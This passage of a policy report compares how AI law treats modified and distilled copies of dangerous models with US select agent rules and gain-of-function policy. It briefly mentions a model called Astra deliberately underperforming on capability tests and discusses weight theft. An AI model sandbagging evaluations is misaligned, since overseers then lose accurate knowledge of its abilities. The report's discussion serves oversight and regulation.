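*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's general ability rather than greatly increasing it. Fine-tuning can still improve a narrow skill considerably. Google's Minerva became much better at mathematics after fine-tuning that took less than a tenth of the original training compute. In 2025 OpenAI tried to measure the danger by fine-tuning its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still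 weaker than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below High in both fields. That is reassuring about gpt-oss-120b, but a copy of a model already above the threshold starts with the dangerous ability. Ansari writes that controls a hosting platform applies from outside the model can survive fine-tuning, unlike those built into it.

Compressing a model barely reduces its accuracy. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtic, Marques and colleagues (2025) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on compressed versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. One 8-bit format lost no accuracy and another lost 1–3%. A compressed copy should therefore inherit its parent's status unless a test shows a large loss. A compressed copy is also easier to steal because it is smaller. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks the 2-terabyte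 model in the earlier example to 500 gigabytes, which a thief could send out in 14 hours instead of 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second.

A merged model combines the weights of several others, for instance by averaging them, and it can outperform all of them. *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2025) describes merging a Japanese language model with two mathematics models. The merged model solved 52% of a set of Japanese mathematics problems, while the best of the three original models solved 30%. Even if every original model passes its safety tests, that doesn't show that the merged model is safe.

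Distillation can transfer a surprising amount of ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large model R1. The exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba are nearly 190 times as numerous. One of DeepSeek's students, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on the same small model instead of distillation, it reached only 47%. This evidence concerns mathematics, and a student learns mainly what its training examples cover. If a filter blocks all of the teacher's answers about growing a virus, distillation will do little to improve the student's ability in that area. Testers should give the student good tools and switch off any refusals, because its score would otherwise partly reflect its willingness to answer.

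Finally, the same weights can be deployed with different safeguards, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The underlying capabilities are identical, so the weights need testing only once, but each set of safeguards needs its own test.

### The European rules for modified models

The AI Act does not say who is responsible when one company changes another's model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to settle this. They don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

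The Commission treats a developer's versions from one pre-training run as a single model, partly because distillation, quantisation and merging blur the boundaries between models. The model's lifecycle starts with that run and continues after release, and the developer has to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in one version can't treat its checkpoints and compressed copies from the same run as separate models with no known dangerous abilities.

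Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

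A company whose modification of such a model passes the one-third test must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its version. The Commission reasons that the original developer couldn't reasonably foresee the effect of such a large change. This implies that the developer should anticipate smaller changes, though the guidelines don't say so explicitly. The Commission also admits that few modifications currently pass the test.

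Control of the weights also matters. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service and never receives the weights, the Commission may treat the developer as having made the change. The new version would then be part of the developer's existing model, however little compute the customer paid for.

The rules for counting compute treat merging and distillation differently. A merged model's total includes the training of all the models that went into it. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations each would give a total of 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the threshold for systemic risk, although the merging itself takes hardly any compute. For a distilled model, the developer has to count the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, unless the answers are public, but not the compute used to train the teacher. That makes sense if the purpose is to measure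 the compute the developer used, but it leaves out the main source of the distilled model's ability.

### Clauses in California and New York

SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a company that trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then uses another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning has made a frontier model.

SB 53 is less clear about later training by a different company. Read literally, the law still counts the original run, so a start-up that cheaply adapts someone else's frontier model could become a frontier developer. It would owe transparency and incident reports, but not the heavier duties that depend on revenue. The start-up could argue that it never "trained" a frontier model in the ordinary sense. The law has no clause on distillation.

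The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model made by distilling a frontier model if the computing power for the new model cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendment removed that clause, so distillation alone no longer seems to bring a smaller model within the act.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with modified copies most fully. It would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of over $100 million. Pistillo and Villalobos list the four kinds of "covered model derivative" in the bill:

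- an unmodified copy
- a copy that someone changed after training in a way other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations
- a copy combined with other software.

The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that these derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks of critical harm. A company that fine-tuned a model using 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, at a cost above $10 million, would have made a new covered model and taken on the duties itself. This divides responsibility more clearly than the EU's rules do. But every kind of derivative is defined as a copy of the original model, so the duties may not have extended to distilled models, which contain none of their teacher's weights.

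### One model and two descendants

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sells it in Europe. A second firm obtains the weights and fine-tunes them with 10<sup>23</sup> operations to make the model better at finding software flaws. A third firm trains a smaller model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, mostly on answers from the second firm's version. The second and third firms also sell their models in Europe, and later tests show that all three models can break into well-defended networks.

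In the EU, the first company has the full systemic-risk duties because its model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The second company would have to use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to pass the one-third test, and it used a hundredth of that. It is also far below the fallback figure. It therefore has none of the duties of a model provider, even though it improved the capability that worries people.

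The third firm has to count the computation used to produce the answers. If the second firm's model uses 500 billion weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word), at about two operations per weight, then producing 10 billion tokens takes 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The third firm's total is 1.01 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk. This is above the Commission's lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for general-purpose models, so the firm has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It has no duty to assess systemic risk or secure the weights unless the Commission designates the model or a court adopts the literal reading of "high-impact capabilities".

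SB 53, either version of the RAISE Act and SB 1047 would cover none of the three models, because all are below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. These laws would give different results only if every figure were ten times as large. The fine-tuning would then cost about $1.4 million and the distilled model about $14 million, at the chip speed used in the earlier European example and an invented price of $2 per chip-hour.

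| Law | Original, 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Fine-tuned with 10<sup>24</sup> | Distilled, 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered | Covered if the original run counts | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Covered | Unclear | A covered model, but with duties only for firms that had spent over $100 million training such models |
| RAISE Act as amended | Covered | Probably as in California | Apparently not covered |
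| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered | Probably a derivative, and the first company's responsibility | Not covered |

The entry for SB 1047 is marked "probably" because a lightly fine-tuned copy counted only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The second firm's version would therefore be covered only if it qualified as a copy combined with other software. No current American law imposes duties for the distilled model, even though it might be nearly as dangerous as the original.

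### Ancestry, computing power or a new test

A rule based on ancestry is the quickest to apply after a discovery. The developer can list the copies and versions it knows about and protect all of them on the same day, before anyone has tested them. But the rule would also cover many harmless models. If a bank distils a frontier model into a tiny one that sorts its email, the tiny model would have the same status as the frontier model. The rule could even cover almost any new model, because so much text on the internet now comes from AI that nearly all of them have learned something from another model. The rule also depends on accurate records, which a company that distils in secret has a strong incentive not to keep.

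Computing power is much easier to check in advance, and a small firm can usually tell where it stands. But a model can gain ability from another model with little computing power, as DeepSeek's student models show. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, since they find that it raises general performance measurably (by about 2%) at roughly that level. The second firm used about a third of 1%, so its fine-tuning would not count. Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest assuming that reusing a model cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. With a multiplier of ten, the third firm's model in the first example would count as 1.01 × 10<sup>25</sup> and just cross the European threshold, but with a multiplier of nine it would not, so the outcome would depend on a very rough estimate.

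A new test measures what is legally relevant, and it would distinguish the bank's email sorter from the third firm's hacking model. But someone has to run it well. If a frontier model has 1,000 fine-tuned versions and a good test takes one team a week, testing them all would take that team almost 20 years. A test can also miss an ability because elicitation is weak or because the model deliberately underperforms, as Astra did when testers told it to.

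A sensible law would probably give copies, checkpoints and compressed, fine-tuned or merged versions the same status as the original until whoever holds them shows through tests that they are clearly below the threshold. It would treat a distilled model the same way only if the developer had knowingly trained it on a large number of answers from a covered model. Training on ordinary text from the internet would not count. The regulator could use computing power and the number of users to decide which versions to test first.

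This works only if the second firm hears about the discovery. The AI Act already requires developers to keep up-to-date documentation for companies that build products on their models, so that those companies understand what the models can do. A newly discovered ability belongs in that documentation, but the guidelines set no deadline for adding it. A law could give the developer a few days to warn every customer it knows has the weights.

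### Weights that anyone can download

A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the model the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. It can take down the download page, but people who already have the weights can keep using them, fine-tune them and pass them on. Anthropic warns that publishing distilled models would spread dangerous abilities beyond any one government's control. Withdrawing the original model would not remove those distilled copies.

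The EU treats the company that develops and uploads an open-source model as its provider, and the European Commission counts the upload as placing the model on the market. Publishers of open-source models are excused from some documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. If it does, they must keep assessing the risk and reporting serious incidents after release, although by then they can do little to reduce the risk. The Commission can ask for a recall, but nobody can fully recall a model once it has been uploaded.

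An open-source licence may forbid particularly dangerous uses, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly. The publisher may also check who downloads the model. These measures might deter a careless company, but someone planning an attack will ignore the licence and get a copy elsewhere.

The most useful duties therefore apply before publication. A developer should fine-tune the model for harmful uses and test the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because somebody else will probably try the same thing. It can also remove dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with small models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats but could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The developer can also offer the model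 through its own servers for a few months first, since a recall would still work if an unexpected ability turned up in that period.

If the discovery comes after publication, the publisher should stop offering the weights and warn the authorities and the defenders most at risk. It should probably warn them privately at first, because attackers would also learn from a public warning which free model to download. It can then give defenders its test results to help them prepare.

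The websites that host model files have no duties as providers under the Commission's guidelines. A legislature could require them to remove a dangerous model when a regulator tells them to, along with any versions whose pages list it as their parent, and to preserve the download records. People could still rename a file or share it privately, and Ansari notes that oversight through platforms becomes less effective once people run a model on their own machines. Cloud companies that run open models for customers have more control, because they can stop running a model or monitor how customers use it. A duty on them would not reach an attacker with enough hardware of their own, but it would cover the many people who have to rent the expensive hardware that large models need.

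## How the select agent rules treat a dangerous organism found by surprise

The US select agent rules set out what people must do when they discover that a germ or poison they hold is far more dangerous than they thought. If a hospital laboratory tests a patient's blood and finds plague, for example, the rules specify whom it must notify, how long it can keep the sample and how to dispose of it lawfully. No AI law now in force covers all three for a model.

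### Registration, security checks and penalties

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants, such as Ebola virus, ricin and foot-and-mouth disease virus. In 2002 Congress required the government to regulate them, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the programme. The rules for human pathogens are in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The Department of Agriculture has parallel rules for animal and plant diseases.

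Nobody may possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. A certificate lasts at most three years and covers one location and specific agents and activities. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. The holder must keep an inventory and admit government inspectors who arrive unannounced.

More dangerous agents require tighter security. A laboratory holding the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, needs at least three security barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can delay an intruder until they arrive. A laboratory holding smallpox needs four barriers, and staff who handle the virus without an escort need Top Secret clearance.

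At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people approved for access. It carried out 196 inspections that year.

The programme can suspend or revoke a registration. The holder must then stop work immediately, secure the agent and follow the government's instructions for disposing of it. A revocation stays in force while the holder appeals. Violators also face civil penalties, which Congress capped at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

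### From identification to the seventh day

A diagnostic laboratory can't know what is in a sample before testing it, so it doesn't have to register in advance for every agent it might find. It is exempt for an agent in a specimen that someone sent for diagnosis, on conditions that begin once it identifies the agent:

1. It must secure the agent against theft, loss and release.
2. It must report the identification to the programme and to whoever supplied the specimen. For some agents it must phone, fax or email immediately. For all of them it must send a form within seven calendar days.
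3. It must destroy the agent on site by a recognised method, or transfer it to an organisation registered to hold it. A transfer needs the programme's approval first.

The deadlines for agents that affect people depend on what the laboratory has found.

| Agent identified in a diagnostic specimen | First report | Transfer or destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that cause anthrax, plague, tularaemia, glanders, melioidosis or botulism; Ebola, Marburg and smallpox viruses | Immediately | 7 days |
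| Botulinum toxin | Immediately | 30 days |
| Staphylococcal enterotoxins | 7 days | 30 days |
| Other listed agents, such as ricin and Lassa fever virus | 7 days | 7 days |

The groups don't follow the tiers exactly. CDC (2024) and the Department of Agriculture added Nipah virus to Tier 1 when they updated the list, but these rules still give a laboratory seven days to report it. Foot-and-mouth disease and African swine fever are among the animal diseases that must be reported immediately, according to a copy of the department's rules on CustomsMobile.

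These periods start when the laboratory identifies the agent, not when it first suspects the agent is present. Older guidance in the National Select Agent Registry's *APHIS/CDC Form 4* let an unregistered laboratory keep a suspect specimen while a reference laboratory confirmed its identity. An equivalent deadline for an AI developer would start when it finally determines that its model has crossed the threshold, rather than when it can no longer rule that out.

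### Why finding an agent is lawful and keeping it is not

A laboratory that receives infected blood has done nothing wrong, and punishing it for what the blood contained would give laboratories a reason not to look too closely. Once the laboratory has identified the agent, it can dispose of it lawfully, so keeping it is a choice. If the laboratory misses the deadline, it loses the exemption and becomes an unregistered holder, and it can hardly claim not to know that. Even keeping the agent as a reference sample counts as possession, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

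The laboratory could in theory register and keep the agent, but it would be unlikely to do so within a week. The programme approved seven new registrations in 2024, and it had received one of those applications in 2019.

Someone who finds an old vial in a freezer has weaker protection, because the exemption covers specimens sent for diagnosis or for testing a laboratory's skills. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Incident Response Plan* guidance covers such finds. It defines a discovery as finding an agent that the finder didn't know was there, and directs unregistered finders to transfer or destroy the agent and notify the programme. But the programme's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* also lists the discovery of an agent in unregistered space as a "serious departure" from the rules. An honest finder is unlikely to go to prison, since the crime requires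 knowledge, but a nervous one might still not report the vial.

CDC has proposed immediate reporting of dangerous organisms found by surprise, using a new form, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*. Clearly promising to protect people who use the form would probably help at least as much as the form itself.

### When a new listing reaches existing stocks

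The government sometimes lists an organism that laboratories already have in their freezers. The time it allows them has varied a lot.

| Agents added | Rule published | Deadline to declare possession | Deadline for full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | October 20, 2005 | None set separately | The same day |
| SARS coronavirus, Lujo virus and Chapare virus | October 5, 2012 | 60 days | 60 days for registered holders, 180 for others |
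| Hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses | November 17, 2021 | 30 days | 90 days |

The 1918 virus killed up to 50 million people. In 2005 scientists published its complete genetic sequence, and CDC researchers and their collaborators used it to rebuild the virus. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005) listed the virus as a select agent with immediate effect, without first asking for comments. This was workable because CDC expected only one to five organisations to add the virus to their registrations or transfer it, and all of them were probably registered already. CDC estimated that amending a registration would take 45 minutes.

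The 2021 listing covers viruses that scientists make by deliberately adding SARS virulence factors, the features that make that virus more harmful, to the virus that causes Covid-19. CDC acknowledged in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) that it could not predict how infectious or virulent these hybrids would be. It treated this uncertainty as a reason to act at once, since a hybrid might spread as easily as the Covid-19 virus and be as deadly as SARS.

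To comply, a registered laboratory would spend about $67 on amending its registration, while a medium-sized unregistered one would spend about $79,000 in its first year. A laboratory could avoid these costs by destroying or transferring its stock. By May 2022 no organisation had asked to add the hybrids to its registration, according to CDC (2022). Perhaps nobody had made any, or the rule had put people off. In either case the early listing cost very little, but it also provided no evidence about how well holders comply.

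The new duties under these rules applied only to holding the organisms from then on, and none of the rules penalized anyone for having made or collected them earlier. A duty to secure existing model weights would work the same way.

### Modified strains and experiments that need approval

A listed agent stays listed after someone modifies it genetically. The rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and lab-made genes that cells or laboratory systems can use to make a listed toxin. Otherwise a laboratory could avoid the rules by storing a virus's genome instead of the virus.

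The holder of a weakened strain can ask the government to exclude it from the rules, but has to supply scientific evidence. Until the government agrees in writing, the strain is regulated like its parent strain. If someone later restores its virulence, the rules apply again. The Department of Agriculture received one new request in 2024, for a strain of African swine fever virus, and denied it.

This resembles the rule suggested earlier for fine-tuned and compressed versions of a dangerous model. Such a rule is easier to apply to pathogens, because the department had only one new strain to assess that year rather than thousands.

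Three kinds of experiment need approval before they start:

- deliberately making a select agent resistant to a drug, if it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control
- making DNA that contains genes for producing select toxins that are lethal at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, which at present means botulinum toxin
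- creating the SARS and Covid-19 hybrids, or adding virulence factors in the other direction.

Scientists also need approval to keep the products of these experiments. The programme received two requests in 2024, both to make versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them.

The select agent rules do little about surprising results. They depend mainly on what a scientist plans to do, much as compute thresholds depend on the size of the training run a developer plans. If an experiment on an unlisted virus unexpectedly makes it more dangerous, the scientist needed no approval under these rules and can usually keep the resulting virus until the government lists it. Separate policies on research that enhances pathogens are meant to cover some of these cases.

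### Identifications, losses and releases in 2024

In 2024, the programme received 1,484 reports of agents identified through diagnosis or verification. Unregistered laboratories sent roughly 360 of them. The programme approved only 22 transfers of agents that these laboratories had found in diagnostic specimens, so the laboratories presumably destroyed most of the rest.

Holders reported no thefts and nine losses. Eight of the losses resulted from poor record-keeping, such as using up a vial without updating the inventory, and the holder recovered the agent in the ninth case. Holders also filed 273 reports of releases, which include any incident that exposes a worker to an agent. None of the releases made anyone ill.

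Unregistered laboratories sent 190 of the 273 release reports, and 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment worked there. According to the programme, one cause is that staff handle a sample on an open bench before they know what it contains. The seven-day deadline can't prevent this, because it starts only after the laboratory has identified the organism. AI developers have the same problem when staff use a model for weeks before anyone discovers how capable it is.

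The record is encouraging, but it comes mostly from the holders' own reports and can't show how many agents are in freezers nobody has checked.

### The smallpox vials of 2014

After smallpox was eradicated, only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, were supposed to keep the virus. On July 1, 2014, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing out a shared cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington. He found 12 cardboard boxes holding 327 vials, six of which were labelled as smallpox virus. The labels suggested that the vials dated from 1946 to 1964.

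According to the FDA's later reconstruction (2016), the scientist opened the boxes at about 12:30 p.m. and told a colleague, but the supervisor they went to see was out. No one called the campus official responsible for select agents until about 5:30. The supervisor then carried the boxes to another building by hand. The official reached the FBI at 6:28 and CDC at 6:35, about six hours after the find. The FDA acknowledged the delay and the improper packaging.

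The system worked reasonably well once the right people knew. The vials went into a registered high-containment laboratory that evening and to CDC on July 7. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reports that overnight testing at CDC confirmed smallpox DNA. Further tests found live virus in two vials. CDC destroyed all six in February 2015 while World Health Organization officials watched.

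The more serious failure was that the FDA had not done a full inventory in 1980, when the world's smallpox stocks were being consolidated, or in 2003, when the select agent programme began. Nobody was in charge of the whole cold room, and scientists had left without disposing of their samples. The rules had covered these vials for 11 years without anyone knowing they were there. Laboratory checks in 2014 led 13 organisations to report finding select agents, so the FDA's cold room was not an isolated case.

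An AI company could lose track of old checkpoints in the same way. The select agent rules now require a full audit of stored agents when the scientist in charge of them leaves or arrives, when a collection moves, and after a theft or loss. A company could audit its stored weights on the same occasions.

### What would work for model weights

The short deadlines would also work well for AI models, if the law started them at the right moment. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to call the government immediately and move its weights to approved storage within seven days. If the seven days began when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, the storage deadline would have been August 13. Starting them at the formal finding, as the rules do for pathogens, would have moved the deadline to September 8, five days after the public release.

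The duty to report thefts would carry over to AI models too. A laboratory must report a stolen agent immediately, even if it gets the agent back. California and New York require AI developers to report stolen model weights only if someone is hurt.

The option to destroy or transfer a dangerous organism is harder to copy in AI law. A hospital loses almost nothing when it destroys a sample of plague, but a developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its model. A developer that had to delete its model or hand it over within a week would have a strong reason to avoid ever concluding that the model is dangerous. A better equivalent of a transfer is to move the weights to approved storage while the developer keeps ownership.

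People who find a forgotten model would need written protection, because the protection for people who find old vials is so uncertain. The safe harbour suggested earlier for developers that test their models could also cover an employee who finds a forgotten checkpoint or a cloud company that finds a copy on its servers.

### Where the comparison fails

The select agent programme works from a shared list. The plague bacterium has the same name in every laboratory, and a new sample is dangerous for the same reasons as the last one. Each new AI model, by contrast, has to be assessed separately, and companies still set most of the thresholds themselves. The 2021 listing of hybrid viruses comes closest to what an AI law would need, because it covers a whole class of viruses by how scientists make them, before anyone knows how dangerous each one is. But the class was narrow, and few people had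 a reason to make these viruses.

Identification is also much faster in biology. CDC confirmed the smallpox DNA overnight, although MPR News' *Smallpox virus found in unsecured NIH lab* (2014) reported that testing whether the virus could still cause disease would take two weeks. AI developers have no equivalent of the overnight test. They have only the slower kind, which measures what a model can do, and its result depends on how well they elicit the model's abilities.

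The biggest difference is that model weights are easier to steal by copying than pathogens are. A scientist can grow a new stock of a pathogen from a tiny amount and leave the original vial looking untouched, which is one reason an inventory of vials can't rule out theft. But a thief has to get into the room, keep the organism alive and know how to grow it. A thief can copy weights perfectly from another continent, and the only trace may be in a log. It is also easier to verify that a pathogen has been destroyed. A laboratory can test whether treated material still contains anything alive, but no test of an erased disk can show that there isn't another copy elsewhere.

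The rules depend heavily on controlling physical material. CDC restricted the rebuilt 1918 virus because its published sequence would let other scientists make it, but the rule left the sequence public. A model's weights are also information, and they are easier to use than the sequence because someone with a copy needs only suitable computers to run the model, whereas rebuilding a virus takes a laboratory and rare skills.

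## The H5N1 experiments and gain-of-function policy

CDC restricted the rebuilt 1918 flu virus but not its published genetic sequence. In late 2011, after two teams had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, American and Dutch officials tried to control publication. By then the teams had finished the experiments and sent their papers to journals. The United States has since moved its checks to earlier stages of research, and in 2026 it added a 24-hour deadline for reporting results that prove more dangerous than expected.

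People usually call this work gain-of-function research. The term covers any research that gives an organism new or stronger properties, and much of it is harmless. The policies concern work that could make a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading.

### Two finished papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads in humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison had a similar result. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

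The US government funded both studies. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) interviews Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. He recalled that Fouchier's laboratory had upgraded its containment for the project and that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking a rule. The team was surprised to succeed, but Fouchier had requested the money to find out whether the virus could become airborne, so the funders could have considered the danger years earlier.

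No general policy required them to. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, had proposed one in 2007. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the proposal had still not received an official response when the dispute began.

The board had no legal power over the papers. In December 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish them only if the details needed to repeat the work were removed. The board's main reason, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, was that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk of deliberate misuse. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that approved researchers would still have received the full details.

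In January 2012 the lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days. They defended its safety and importance but wanted time for a public debate. The pause eventually lasted a year. It probably held because so few people did this work that most of them could commit to it in a single letter.

The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12–6 for Fouchier's (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Both papers appeared that year.

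### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government wanted its own review of Fouchier's paper before it went to an American journal. An export licence was "the only instrument available", according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. The US Commerce Department also used export controls in its 2026 order against Anthropic.

EU export rules covered applied research on dangerous pathogens but exempted fundamental research. Fouchier called his work fundamental, though at other times he had described it as a way to prevent or treat bird flu. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes his refusal to apply for a permit. He risked up to six years in prison and soon applied under protest. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that he received the permit on April 27.

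Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. It reasoned that Erasmus already had the licence it had requested, so there was nothing to decide. The judges never settled whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific paper. Van der Bruggen thought the requirement still applied in practice, and that the next scientist to object should sue before applying for a licence.

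A licence was also poorly suited to controlling information. Fouchier had already announced his main result in Malta. Van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch journal might not formally need a licence, even though readers abroad could see it online within minutes.

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult whenever their results or circumstances changed. The government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its own export and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

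### Checks before the experiment

The US government issued its first general policy in March 2012, the same month the advisory board reversed itself. It covered federally funded work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins if the work could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. Funding agencies had to weigh the risks and could refuse funding. Epstein finds that this policy would have identified the H5N1 experiments at the proposal stage.

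In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a stricter review for work that could make H5N1 spread between mammals. HHS would fund this work only if the resulting virus could also arise naturally. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because research on a virus that would never otherwise exist creates a danger without preparing anyone for a natural one.

A second policy, issued in 2014, gave universities a larger role. Scientists had to refer worrying work to a review committee at their institution. The institution had 30 days after the review to notify the funding agency. If the committee found the work to be of concern, the institution had 90 days to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

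That October the White House stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible. It was responding to accidents at government laboratories, including the discovery of the forgotten smallpox vials and the contamination of a milder flu virus with H5N1. HHS ended its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review framework. The framework covered proposals that could reasonably be expected to create a pathogen likely to spread widely in people and make many of them seriously ill, whatever organism the scientists started with.

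Some researchers objected to the words "reasonably anticipated", arguing that if they could predict what an experiment would produce, they wouldn't need to do it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on a forecast, since it is too late to decide once the experiment is over. The May 2024 policy eventually defined the phrase to mean that experts saw a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, even if they were not confident of it.

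In a 2022 law, Congress told the White House to make sure its policy also identified research that fell outside review at first but later produced unexpected results. In its 2024 policy, the White House accordingly told scientists to keep evaluating their work, including the vaccine research and surveillance of wild viruses that the 2017 rules had exempted.

### The 2025 order and the 24-hour rule

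President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) carried out the order with a notice on June 18, described in University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Institutions had until June 30 to find and report such projects among their existing work.

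The replacement policy took more than 14 months, and the United States Government (2026) issued it on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include greater harm, easier transmission and the revival of an extinct pathogen. The policy has no list of organisms, so the ban can apply to research on any pathogen.

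Its duties after an unexpected result depend on how serious the result is. If a project only has the potential to produce one of the outcomes, the lead scientist should halt it, analyse the risks and benefits with the institution's review committee, and inform the funding agency. If the project may already meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Because the wording is "may meet", the 24 hours begin when the scientist suspects that the project meets the definition, even if this hasn't been confirmed.

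| Policy | Work it covered | What a surprising result required |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents, seven effects | Mainly review by the funding agency |
| 2014, for institutions | The same | Referral to a committee, then notice within 30 days of its review |
| 2014 funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Depended on the terms of the grant |
| 2017 | Likely pandemic pathogens | Depended largely on the terms of the grant |
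| 2024 | A somewhat wider group | Continued evaluation and referral for review |
| 2025 order | Possible dangerous gain-of-function work | Suspension until new rules were in place |
| 2026 | Any pathogen, seven outcomes | An immediate halt and notice within 24 hours |

The 2026 deadline is shorter than the one for many laboratory accidents. NIH (2026) gives institutions 30 days to report significant problems, though they must report some exposures to dangerous organisms immediately.

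The new policy is a condition of funding rather than a statute. An institution that breaks it can lose its current grants and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years. Grant terms must also make compliance material to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who lied to get government money. Penalties can apply even to a "failure to recognize" dangerous research.

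However, the policy doesn't specify what happens to the organism. A hospital that finds plague must destroy or transfer it within seven days, but a scientist who accidentally makes a more dangerous virus only has to stop work and report it, unless the virus is also a select agent.

Much of this is not yet in operation. Funding agencies had until about November 17 to publish guidance, and grants are due to include the new terms by mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until its own requirements are in place.

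### A danger nobody planned for

Arguments for duties tied to results usually begin with mousepox. Australian scientists altered the virus, hoping to control pest mice by making them infertile. The altered virus instead killed mice that should have been resistant, including some that had been vaccinated. The scientists published the result in early 2001, and others worried that someone might alter smallpox in the same way.

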